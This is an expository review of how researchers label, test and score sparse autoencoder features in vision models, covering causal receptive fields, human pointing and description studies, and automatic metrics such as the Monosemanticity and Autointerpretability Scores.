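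Labels that are too broad are especially hard to spot when several properties occur together. Gu and colleagues show two features that were active in the same places on nearly identical images. One represented whether a pattern was present, and the other represented how dense it was. A person looking at each feature's images would probably name the pattern and give both features the same label.

Another of their features was active on birds with pale tail feathers. Based on the images with high and low activations, the feature could have represented several things, including the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or whether the bird was flying. When the researchers increased the feature's activation and generated an image from the result, the tail became brighter and whiter. This supports "bright white tail feathers" over the other explanations. More photographs of white-tailed birds in flight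 would not have helped to distinguish between them.

Different images reveal the two kinds of error. If a label is too narrow, some images outside it activate the feature, and looking at weaker activations may turn them up. If a label is too broad, some images within it don't activate the feature, and these never appear in a gallery of activating images. For example, suppose a dataset has 5,000 cat pictures and a feature labelled "cat" is active on only the 500 that show Siamese cats. Every picture in the gallery fits the label, however far down one looks. But the feature is missing from the lists of 90% of cat pictures, and someone who takes its absence to mean "no cat" will be wrong about all of them. To find the error, one has to collect cat pictures without using the feature. (The "dog" feature in the worked example left such a gap because "dog in snow" had absorbed some of the dogs.)

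### A highlighted patch may not be the cause

SAEs trained on patch vectors show where in an image a feature is active, and people often use the location to choose a label. For example, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) selects the images with the highest average activation across their patches and displays the patch activations as a mask over each image. If the mask covers a dog's ears, "dog ears" seems a natural label.

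Self-attention mixes information between patches, so by a late layer a feature can be active on a patch showing floor because of an object elsewhere in the picture.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, propose a method called Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) to find the part of the image that is responsible:

1. Find the patch where the feature is most active.
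2. Starting from this activation, work backwards through the SAE's encoder and the layers of the vision transformer, dividing the credit among the inputs at each step.
3. Record how much credit reaches each patch of the original image.

The resulting map is the feature's effective receptive field for that image. The researchers tried several ways of dividing the credit, and AttnLRP worked best. It has rules designed for the attention steps, where information moves between patches.

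Han and colleagues applied CaFE to SAEs for a large CLIP vision transformer, one for each layer. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but its effective receptive field highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They say the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who labelled the feature from its most active patch might have called it "floor".

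The map for the "roaring face" feature showed that its activation depended on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth. Someone labelling the feature by eye might call it "open mouth", because the mouth is the obvious thing to name, and would then wrongly expect it to activate on a picture of a mouth alone.

#### How often the location misleads

The researchers inspected the first 100 features in each layer and marked those whose most active patches didn't match the effective receptive field. Such features were rare before layer 9, and those few were active only on the class token, which has no location in the image. The mismatch was most common in layer 22, at about 14%. Many of the mismatched features represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "knight in armour" and "three".

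For most features, the highlighted patches were roughly in the right place. With only 100 features per layer, the share in layer 22 could be anywhere from about 9% to 22% from sampling error alone, and the first 100 features may not be typical of the dictionary. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their manual judgements were subjective.

#### The patch insertion test

To test whether CaFE finds the patches responsible for a feature's activation, Han and colleagues added patches from the original image to a blank one, starting with those ranked most important. If the ranking is good, the activation recovers after only a few patches. They summarised the result as the area under the curve of activation against patches added.

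An invented example with four patches shows how the score works. Suppose a feature needs both pills and a frowning face, and has an activation of 10 on the complete image:

| Order in which patches are added | Activation after each patch | Average share of full activation |
|---|---|---|
| pills, face, floor, wall | 0, 9, 10, 10 | 73% |
| floor, wall, pills, face | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 25% |

Han and colleagues compared the CaFE ranking with one that put the most active patches first. They describe CaFE as recovering the activation much better across the layers, with a modest improvement even for features that were active in the right place. They show these results in a chart but don't state the areas in the text, so there is no stated figure to compare with other work.

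The test is still more convincing than the maps alone, because adding patches changes the input. But a few patches on a blank background look nothing like the photographs CLIP was trained on, so a feature may behave differently on them.

CaFE also shows only where the evidence is. If a bird's white tail causes an activation, the map will highlight the tail, but it won't show whether the colour, shape or pose matters. The label "Despair" is still a person's interpretation of pills and a frown. Using a more literal label, such as "spilled pills with a frowning face", would avoid assuming that the feature responds to other images of despair.

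### Small changes to the input

If a label captures what a feature responds to, small changes to the input that preserve its meaning should not switch the feature on or off. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but not on any vision models.

The researchers searched for single tokens that would change the active features as much as possible when substituted into a text or added to its end. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, one token reduced the overlap with the original strongest features to roughly 20–30%. In attacks on individual features, the researchers switched off about 90% of the features they targeted. They could also switch off features with clear, consistent labels in a public library, even on texts that normally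 activated them strongly.

The language models themselves changed much less. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could still detect the general topic or sentiment of the altered texts, missing it at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. So the SAE features changed even though much of the information they were supposed to describe remained.

Ordinary changes did less harm. When Li and colleagues replaced a word with a synonym, 66–73% of the active features stayed the same, and none of the individual features they were tracking, which included the strongest for each text, switched on or off. This is fairly reassuring for someone who reads only the top of a list, as long as nobody has designed the changes to alter those features.

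Vision SAEs are probably vulnerable to deliberate attacks, because tiny changes to pixels can fool vision models. But we can't assume that the percentages for language models apply to images, because images have no direct equivalent of replacing a word with a synonym.

### Treating a label as a hypothesis

One reply to all these problems is that a label doesn't need to be correct to be useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most valuable for discovering concepts that researchers didn't know to look for. They accept that SAEs do worse than simpler methods at some tasks, such as detecting a concept the user has already specified. Their examples come from text. A researcher might want to know which concepts make people click on headlines, and an SAE feature might suggest "surprise". The researcher can then mark headlines as surprising or not without using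 the SAE, and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. A wrong label would lead to a failed test rather than a false conclusion.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* similarly treats the features of vision models as a source of hypotheses for controlled experiments. This is a good defence of SAEs as research tools, but only if someone runs the experiments. A person who reads the top five labels for a photograph and concludes that the model detected a leopard, long grass and a watermark is treating untested hypotheses as results.

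A careful reader can test a label with a few checks that need only the SAE and some images:

1. Write down a prediction before looking at more images, including what should not activate the feature. For Fry's "Italy" feature, this might be "Italian street signs and flags, but not Spanish signs or German ambulances". Without a written prediction, it is easy to explain away whatever turns up.
2. Mix the top images with sets of random images and look for themes without knowing which is which. If the random sets seem to have themes too, the standard for a theme is too low.
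3. Look at images from the whole range of activations. Ten images drawn at random from each fifth of the active images give a much better idea of the feature than the top 50.
4. Look for near misses. Searching for images with similar embeddings on which the feature is zero gives pairs like those of Gu and colleagues. For a "leopard" label, pictures of tigers, cheetahs and jaguars are also worth trying, as are leopards found without the feature's help.
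5. Repeat the process with a second dataset from a different source, and compare the strength of the activations as well as the images.

To score the written prediction, a second person can choose pairs of images and hide their activations. The reader then uses the label to guess which image in each pair activates the feature more. Someone guessing at random would get at least 9 out of 10 pairs right about 1% of the time.

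A label's score depends on which images are used to test it. Chiaburu and colleagues automate a similar check by having a language model write a label from five of a feature's top ten images, then use the label to predict activations on the other five and on five random images. Holding back some of the top images tests whether the label fits more than the pictures it was written from. But if a feature responds only to Siamese cats, the label "cat" could still do well, because five random images are unlikely to include another kind of cat.

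None of these checks fully separates a concept from the things that usually appear with it. That requires editing an image to change only the concept, as Klotz and colleagues do.

Checking a whole dictionary this way would take even longer than labelling it by hand. But at ten minutes per feature, checking the five strongest features of one image would take less than an hour, and a reader can save more time by checking only the features that a conclusion depends on.

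## Do people understand the features when they are tested?

Suppose the nine top-activating images of a feature show ducks on a lake, but the feature responds to the ripples in the water. Someone who looks at the images will probably think "ducks". Whether a study exposes the mistake depends on what it asks the person to do:

| Task | Result for someone who thinks "ducks" |
|---|---|
| Say whether the feature looks interpretable | "Yes", which counts as a success |
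| Describe the feature | "Ducks", which fits the top images |
| Agree with other people | High agreement, if the others also think "ducks" |
| Pick which of two new images activates the feature | Right for a duck pond and a kitchen, wrong for an empty lake and a duck on grass |
| Point to where the feature is active in a new image | A click on the duck, which misses most of the ripples |

The first task is the weakest test because people can answer without making any claim about the feature that could turn out to be false. It is also common. For example, Rao and colleagues' participants rated how consistent a feature's images looked, and Daujotas's reviewer rated finished labels.

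### Rating features and neurons

Ratings are more useful for comparing two kinds of unit, as long as the raters don't know which kind they are seeing. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used ratings this way. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on images with class labels. For each layer, they drew 640 visualisations at random from the SAE's features and the model's own neurons. Raters answered whether each one was interpretable with "Yes" (1 point), "Maybe" (0.5) or "No" (0), and gave a brief explanation.

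The researchers rated the visualisations, then recruited 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no special knowledge of the field to do the same. In every layer, both groups found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons. Scores were higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where features often represented something abstract, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. The paper plots the average scores but doesn't state them in the text or discuss the three models' ratings separately.

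The researchers also annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into 11 categories. These included "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", the latter for features whose patches and images had nothing recognisable in common. The paper charts the share of features in each category but gives no figure for the uninterpretable ones. It describes the patterns as similar in all three models. The researchers refined the annotations by repeatedly cross-checking them, which catches mistakes but means the final categories can't be used to measure how often two people would have agreed independently.

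The comparison with neurons is the most convincing part of the study. A tendency to see patterns everywhere would raise the scores of both features and neurons, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But it could still inflate the share of features that people call interpretable.

The students may not have looked very closely either. The 6,600 annotations imply 11 layers per model. If the students divided the visualisations for one model equally, each rated 440 in about two hours, or one every 16 seconds. That left time for a first impression but little time to consider another explanation.

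Ratings also depend on what raters are shown. A feature in an early layer may be active on a single patch, so raters can learn little about it from a gallery of whole images. The researchers therefore also showed the patches that activated each feature most strongly and information about related classes. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the patch grid. A rater who saw only whole images would probably have called it uninterpretable.

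### Choosing between two images

Forced-choice tests require people to use what they have understood. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), Borowski and colleagues introduced the method for vision networks in 2021. Participants saw the images that activated a neuron most and those that activated it least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

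In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to 80 units from each of nine vision and vision-language models. They concluded that more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable.

However, participants can answer correctly without any idea of what the neuron detects. If the least activating images all show corn, and one of the two new images also shows corn, they can infer that the other is the answer.

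To see how much the shortcut matters, Colin and colleagues repeated the test on two of the nine models, replacing the most activating images with ones that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 in activation. These images carried little information about the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%. On ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. On ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials.

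In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, the order reverses. ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline, and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own.

The reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 has a higher baseline, so it has less room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100% gives 57–58% for both models, a tie. The control still shows that a three-point difference in raw accuracy is too small to rank two models. Both original scores were far above the baselines, which suggests that participants did learn something from the top images.

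People could rely less on elimination if the choice were harder. One way to make it harder is to show them pairs of nearly identical photographs, like those Gu and colleagues gave to a model instead of people.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced forced choice with two other tasks. They recruited about 440 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their quality checks.

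Participants received the same explanation of a feature in both tasks. It consisted of a synthetic picture and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In the pointing task, participants clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new photograph. In the description task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

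The study covered six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four, which the paper calls foundation models, were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all the same size as ViT-B. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. For each model, the researchers trained a TopK SAE with K = 38 on patch vectors from the end of the network.

#### Scoring a click

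A click's score depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hottest pixel scores 1, and a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. If a feature is concentrated in one spot, so that 80% of the pixels are cooler than average, a click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the others scores 0.75. If the feature is more spread out and only 50% of the pixels are cooler than average, the same click scores 0.9.

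The average score for random clicking depends on the heatmap, although Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level. Every value of $p$ is equally likely for a random click, so the average score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. The scale therefore scores concentrated features a little too low.

#### Scoring a description

The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they cut a small square around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to calculate the average cosine similarity between the description and the squares. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The chance level was 0.19, the average for descriptions paired with images from other features. To measure agreement, they used a language model that turns sentences into vectors to calculate how similar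 different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

A label can score well on plausibility even if it is too broad. In one of the paper's examples, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29, while "stingray" scored 0.26, which is still far above chance. The comparison also uses only the top images, so "ducks" would score well for the ripple feature if the squares included the ducks.

#### Results

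The table gives each model's median for the main scores, along with a second version of the pointing score that uses heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

| Model | Pointing (RISE) | Pointing (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
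| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People scored well above 0.5 at pointing on all six models, so they understood something about where many of the features were active. The ViT-B result is close to the best one could expect, because when the researchers treated the hottest point of each HSIC heatmap as a click, those clicks scored only 0.89 to 0.95 on the RISE heatmaps.

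All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement, and Colin and colleagues conclude that they are less interpretable than a supervised model of the same size. The size of the gap is less certain because it varies with the heatmap method. With RISE heatmaps, ViT-B scores 0.063 higher than the best foundation model on the pointing task. With HSIC heatmaps, the difference is only 0.014, and ViT-S scores below both DINOv3 and CLIP. SigLIP and DINOv2 score poorly with both methods.

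The ranking by plausibility depends partly on the scorer too. CLIP ranks first among the foundation models when a CLIP model scores the descriptions. It falls behind both DINO models when BLIP, another image-text model, scores them instead. But among the five models of the same size, ViT-B ranks first and SigLIP last with every scorer tested.

The confidence ratings show why it is risky to rely only on people's reports of whether a feature makes sense. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last in pointing (with RISE heatmaps) and agreement, and second to last in plausibility. Average confidence varied only from 3.38 to 3.68, so the effect is small.

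### Are stronger models harder to understand?

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation across the six models between the interpretability scores and performance at classifying images, outlining objects or telling which patches belong to the same object. They call performance and interpretability largely independent. They therefore reject the explanation that features become harder to understand as models improve, even though the foundation models classified ImageNet photographs better than the supervised ones.

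Six models are too few to support such a strong conclusion. The correlations for classification and outlining were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, but even −0.77 was not significant (p = 0.072), so a real trade-off could easily have gone undetected. The correlations for object grouping were close to zero.

The two DINO models are better evidence that a trade-off is avoidable. DINOv3 is newer and more capable than DINOv2, yet people pointed to its features much more accurately. The paper links this to DINOv3's training, which explicitly encourages local features.

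More generally, models with features confined to small regions scored higher. This locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score and 0.99 with plausibility. People can see what to look at when the active region is small, but have to guess what the whole area has in common when it is diffuse. However, the researchers calculated locality from the same heatmaps they used to score the clicks, so the method could account for part of the correlation with the pointing score. Models whose similarity judgements matched people's at the level of broad categories also tended to score higher, and six models are too few to separate this explanation from locality.

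The choice of photographs may also have helped the supervised models. The study used ImageNet to train the SAEs, choose the features and test the participants. Supervised vision transformers usually learn from ImageNet's classes, so their features may be easier to recognise in ImageNet pictures than in other pictures.

### Which features people see

The two studies sampled features differently, and their results answer different questions. The residual replacement study drew features at random, so its ratings describe a typical entry in the dictionary. Colin and colleagues began with images:

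1. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes among 559 broader ones and picked one random photograph for each.
2. For each photograph, they ranked the features by how much they contributed to a classifier's prediction.
3. They kept the top three, which gave 1,677 combinations of a photograph and a feature for each model.

This is much closer to reading the list of features for a single image, though the list isn't quite the same, because a feature with a high activation can contribute little to the prediction. The same feature could come up for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

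Before choosing the top three features, the researchers excluded those active on more than 10% of patches. This removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per model, a small part of dictionaries with up to 7,680 features. But features this common could appear in the lists of many images, so a reader may see them often despite their being few. They may also carry real information, like the frequently active language-model features that Sun and colleagues studied. The pointing scores therefore don't cover some features that a person would see in an unfiltered list.

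Participants also knew that the feature was present somewhere in the new photograph, so their clicks show whether they could locate it, but not whether they could recognize when it was absent. Someone who reads "leopard" at the top of a list has to rely on the feature not activating on other animals, which this task doesn't test.

### Random controls

Without a control, it is hard to know how well people would do with a meaningless feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators often saw patterns even in random sets of sentences. The residual replacement study used neurons for comparison but does not mention using random sets of images.

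Colin and colleagues ran their control on the older forced-choice task and report no equivalent for the pointing task. They warned participants that a feature isn't necessarily about the main object in the picture, but a participant who ignored the explanation and always clicked on the main object would probably still score above 0.5, since many features respond to objects. Giving some participants the explanation of one feature and the heatmap of another would show how much of the 0.71 to 0.86 comes from understanding the feature.

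Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, used random controls of this kind, although they tested labels for icons and the concepts linked to them, not whether people understood features. In one experiment, three people judged each of 100 icons with its own labels and again with random ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the match between icon and abstract label at 3.86 on average with the right label and 1.85 with a random one. They also checked a list of ten concrete words for each icon and marked an average of 0.68 words as missing from the picture when the list was right and 8.36 when it was random, so they weren't simply accepting whatever they saw.

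A second experiment tested whether a concept in the picture helps communicate the icon's meaning, as fire might for "angry". People found a specific connection in 74.6% of the real pairs that had a majority verdict, and in 22.9% of the mismatched pairs. The mismatched pairs serve as a baseline, so not all of the 74.6% counts as evidence for the labels.

### How noisy are the answers?

Online participants work quickly for small payments. Colin and colleagues paid $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes. They kept only people who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and finished in a normal time. About one in seven failed at least one of these checks. Removing careless answers makes the comparison between models more reliable, but the practice trials may also have removed attentive people who found features hard to understand, so the scores could be somewhat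 higher than the general public's would be.

Even careful people disagree about how a concept appears in an image. In Ding and colleagues' second experiment, three annotators classified how each of 375 concepts appeared in an icon, for example as a visible object or as written text. For 56 concepts, there was no clear majority. The automatic labels matched the majority for 84.6% of the other 319, or 72% of all 375 if the unresolved concepts are counted as failures.

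More answers per feature would reduce the noise, but Colin and colleagues preferred to test more features. In a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, they calculated how much the result of a smaller study would differ from the full result. Using 60 of the neurons typically changed the result by 0.006, while keeping all 80 but using one image and three trials for each changed it by about 0.028. The 0.006 understates the error because the 60 neurons came from the same 80. Based on the pilot, the typical error for 60 newly drawn neurons would be about 0.013, which is still small compared with the gap of 0.15 between the best and worst models in the pointing task.

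This design reveals little about any single feature. The 1,677 trials per model amount to about three clicks per feature for CLIP and 1.3 for ViT-B. The description task covered about 300 features per model, with roughly three descriptions each before exclusions. One person's lucky click can make a feature look well understood, and two people who both name the duck can give it high agreement.

Smaller human studies may have the opposite problem of collecting many opinions about very few features. This matters when researchers use people's judgments to validate an automatic score, as Chiaburu and colleagues did with a user survey. Testing whether people understand a particular feature would require dozens of participants for that feature, and new images in which it is active, weak and absent.

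## Can interpretability be scored automatically?

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many for dozens of people to judge each one, so researchers also use scores that a program can compute. Some measure how similar a feature's images are. Others measure how well a written label predicts where the feature is active, or how closely the feature matches existing human annotations.

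### Measuring how similar the images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the Monosemanticity Score (MS). It is the average similarity between pairs of images, and a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly:

1. Run a large set of images through a separate vision model and compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the embeddings of every two images. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 for their main results, although most of their SAEs decomposed CLIP.
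2. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result $\tilde{a}_i$ for image $i$.
3. Weight each pair by the product of its two rescaled activations, and take the weighted average:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{a}_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} \tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{a}_j}$$

Suppose a feature is active on only three images, A, B and C, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A and B show ducks on a lake, and C shows a boat.

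| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.7 | | 0.86 |

The score is 0.86 / 1.7, or about 0.51. This is higher than the plain average of the three similarities, 0.40, because the two duck pictures count for more. Images on which the feature is inactive have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the score.

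The method requires no labels, and nobody has to decide how many top images to include. But the score doesn't depend on how many images activate the feature, so a feature active on only two nearly identical pictures scores close to 1.

#### SAE features and neurons

Pach and colleagues found much higher scores for SAE features than for CLIP's own neurons. These are the results for the last layer of a large CLIP model, with Matryoshka SAEs of different sizes:

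| Units | Average MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE with as many features as neurons | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| SAE with 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| SAE with 64 times as many | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Even in the smallest SAE, about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on having more features than neurons.

The highest score is a poor summary of a dictionary. A large dictionary is more likely to contain an exceptional feature, and it has more features that are active on only a few images. Going from 4 to 64 times as many features raised the highest score to 1.00 but lowered the average from 0.23 to 0.13.

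The neurons' score of 0.01 is also less informative than it looks. A typical neuron has a different value on every image, so after rescaling, nearly all images get a substantial weight. Suppose the average rescaled value is 0.5, so an average pair has a weight of about 0.25. The 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set form 1.25 billion pairs, and a neuron's top 16 images form only 120 of them. Even if those 16 images were identical, they would raise the neuron's score by less than a millionth.

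The MS of a neuron is therefore almost exactly the average similarity of two random images, whatever its top images show. The scores fit this explanation, since Pach and colleagues report an average of 0.0135 for the neurons of all five layers they tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. An SAE feature can score higher because it is zero on most images. So the comparison shows that SAE features are active on groups of similar images, but it can't show how much more coherent their top images look than those of neurons. The human ratings in the residual replacement study are better evidence of that difference.

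Stricter sparsity also raised the scores, but it made the reconstructions worse. With at most 50 features per image on average, the SAE explained 74.9% of the variance, but with one feature per image it explained only 31.3%. An SAE that uses one feature per image mostly sorts images into groups, which may be very coherent, rather than decomposing each image into several features.

#### The choice of encoder

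The scores depend heavily on which model supplies the similarities. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the average score rose from 0.01 to 0.48 for the same neurons and from 0.23 to 0.62 for the SAE with four times as many features.

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trace such differences to anisotropy, meaning that a model's embeddings crowd together in some directions. On a smaller version of ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another image-text model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. CLIP also gave the highest MS and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever model the SAE decomposed.

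A score of 0.5 can therefore be very good with DINOv2 and no better than chance with CLIP. Subtracting the neurons' score as a baseline removes most of the difference. The SAE with four times as many features covers about 22% of the distance from the baseline to 1 with DINOv2, and about 27% with CLIP.

#### Comparing the score with human judgement

To check the MS against human judgement, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed two sets of images side by side, each containing the 16 top-activating images of one unit, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The units came from three SAEs and from CLIP's own neurons. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority answer counted.

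The majority chose the unit with the higher MS in 82.8% of cases. Agreement rose with the gap between the two scores, from 56.6% when they differed by less than 0.1 to 81% for differences of 0.3 to 0.4 and 100% for differences above 0.8.

The overall agreement of 82.8% would probably be lower for randomly chosen pairs of features. The researchers balanced the pairs across the range of score differences and gave each interval equal weight. In the SAE with an average score of 0.23, the standard deviation was 0.19, so two random features often differ by less than 0.2, a range where agreement was 56% to 66%.

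People agreed with the score about equally often when it used CLIP similarities. The choice of encoder therefore affects the size of the score more than it affects which of two features scores higher.

The question was about the similarity of the images, which the MS also measures. For the ripple feature whose top images show ducks, people would judge the set coherent and the MS would be high, but neither result would reveal that the label "ducks" is wrong.

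#### Replacing the encoder with the SAE's own features

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs no separate model. It is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of shared and distinct features. They count a feature as active on an image only if its activation is above its average during training. To score a feature, they take pairs of images that activate it and divide the number of active features the two images share by the number active on either. If the active features are "duck", "lake" and "reeds" on one image and "duck", "lake" and "boat" on the other, the result is 2/4, or 0.5. The feature's score is the average over up to 1,000 random pairs.

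For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the TMS and the MS ranked the features of a dictionary similarly, with a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. In one DINOv3 dictionary, the two scores put a pair of features in opposite orders. The first feature's top images mixed islands with musical instruments, and the second's mixed animals, textures, boats and food. Both had an MS of about 0.3, with the second slightly higher, but the TMS was 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second, which seems the more sensible order.

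A score that relies on the SAE's own features can also be misleading. If a thousand meaningless features always switch on together, as Fry's weak features seem to, any two images that activate them share at least a thousand features, so each of those features could get a high TMS. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for this by measuring how much the original embeddings vary among the images that activate a feature.

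They also trained a classifier on each SAE's features and set the most important feature for a class to zero. The classifier tended to lose more accuracy on that class when the SAE had a higher average score. The correlations were 0.84 for TMS and 0.88 for MS with DINOv3, and 0.78 and 0.72 with CLIP. But SAEs with fewer active features per image tended to have both higher scores and larger accuracy drops, so sparsity alone could explain much of the correlation.

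### Predicting activations from a label

The Autointerpretability Score (AIS) tests a feature's label instead of a set of images. Bills and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2023. One language model, the explainer, writes a label describing what activates a feature. Another, the simulator, uses the label to predict the feature's activations on new text.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this to images by turning parts of each picture into text:

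1. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares. LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts pictures and text, captions each square, with instructions to describe textures, shapes and colours.
2. Average the feature's activations within each square and convert them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Give the explainer the captions and activations from five of the feature's ten top-activating images, and ask for the visual concept they have in common.
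4. Give the simulator this explanation and the captions from ten new images, of which five are the remaining top images and five are random. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each of the 160 squares.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The researchers used one of Google's Gemma models as both explainer and simulator.

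Because the AIS compares squares within an image, it can catch errors that the MS can't. Suppose again that a feature responds to ripples, and that the simulator receives either a correct or an incorrect label:

| Square | True activation | Predicted from "ripples" | Predicted from "ducks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water with ripples | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Duck surrounded by ripples | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Duck's head in front of reeds | 1 | 0 | 10 |
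| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.99 for "ripples" and 0.07 for "ducks". The simulator can predict the "ripples" activations only if the captions mention ripples. If the captions say "blue water" for both a calm lake and a rippled one, it can't predict which has the higher activation.

#### What the scores were

The AIS depends on what the captions describe. For one SAE, the average AIS over 100 features was 0.35, and randomly shuffling the captions lowered it to -0.01. A simulator that ignored the captions would have produced about the same average both times.

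A label can be incomplete even when its AIS is high. Gemma described one feature of a bird-photograph dictionary as responding to green vegetation, and this explanation had an AIS of 0.76. But among the squares used to write it, one described as blue sky had an activation of 6, while a grassy field had 5. Although the label predicted most of the differences between squares, it would not lead a reader to expect the feature to be active on sky.

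The test images make this more likely. Half come from the top of the feature's range and half are random, so much of a label's score comes from separating these two groups. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the predictions. On several grassy squares in this example, the true activation was 5 and the prediction was 9, which lowers the score only a little if the true and predicted activations are both low on squares without vegetation.

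The score also depends on the language model. For the same SAE features, the average AIS was 0.20 with a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters, 0.35 with one of 12 billion and 0.33 with one of 26 billion. Scores for two dictionaries are therefore comparable only if the same models wrote the captions, explanations and predictions.

#### The survey

In a survey, Chiaburu and colleagues gave people nearly the same task as they gave Gemma. Participants saw five images with the activation of each square marked as low, medium or high, and described what activated the feature. They then predicted the activations of the 16 squares in each of ten new images. Participants took an average of 25 minutes to do this for two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Of 21 participants, 16 gave specific enough descriptions to be included.

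Most of these participants identified the branches and the water. Some descriptions were vaguer, such as one suggesting that the model attended to the animal's surroundings. Gemma's predictions were more accurate than people's on both features:

| Feature | Gemma's score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The researchers then compared Gemma and the participants image by image. They left out six of the 20 test images because the true activations were zero everywhere, which leaves the correlation undefined. On the remaining 14, Gemma tended to predict well on the same images as people did, with a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

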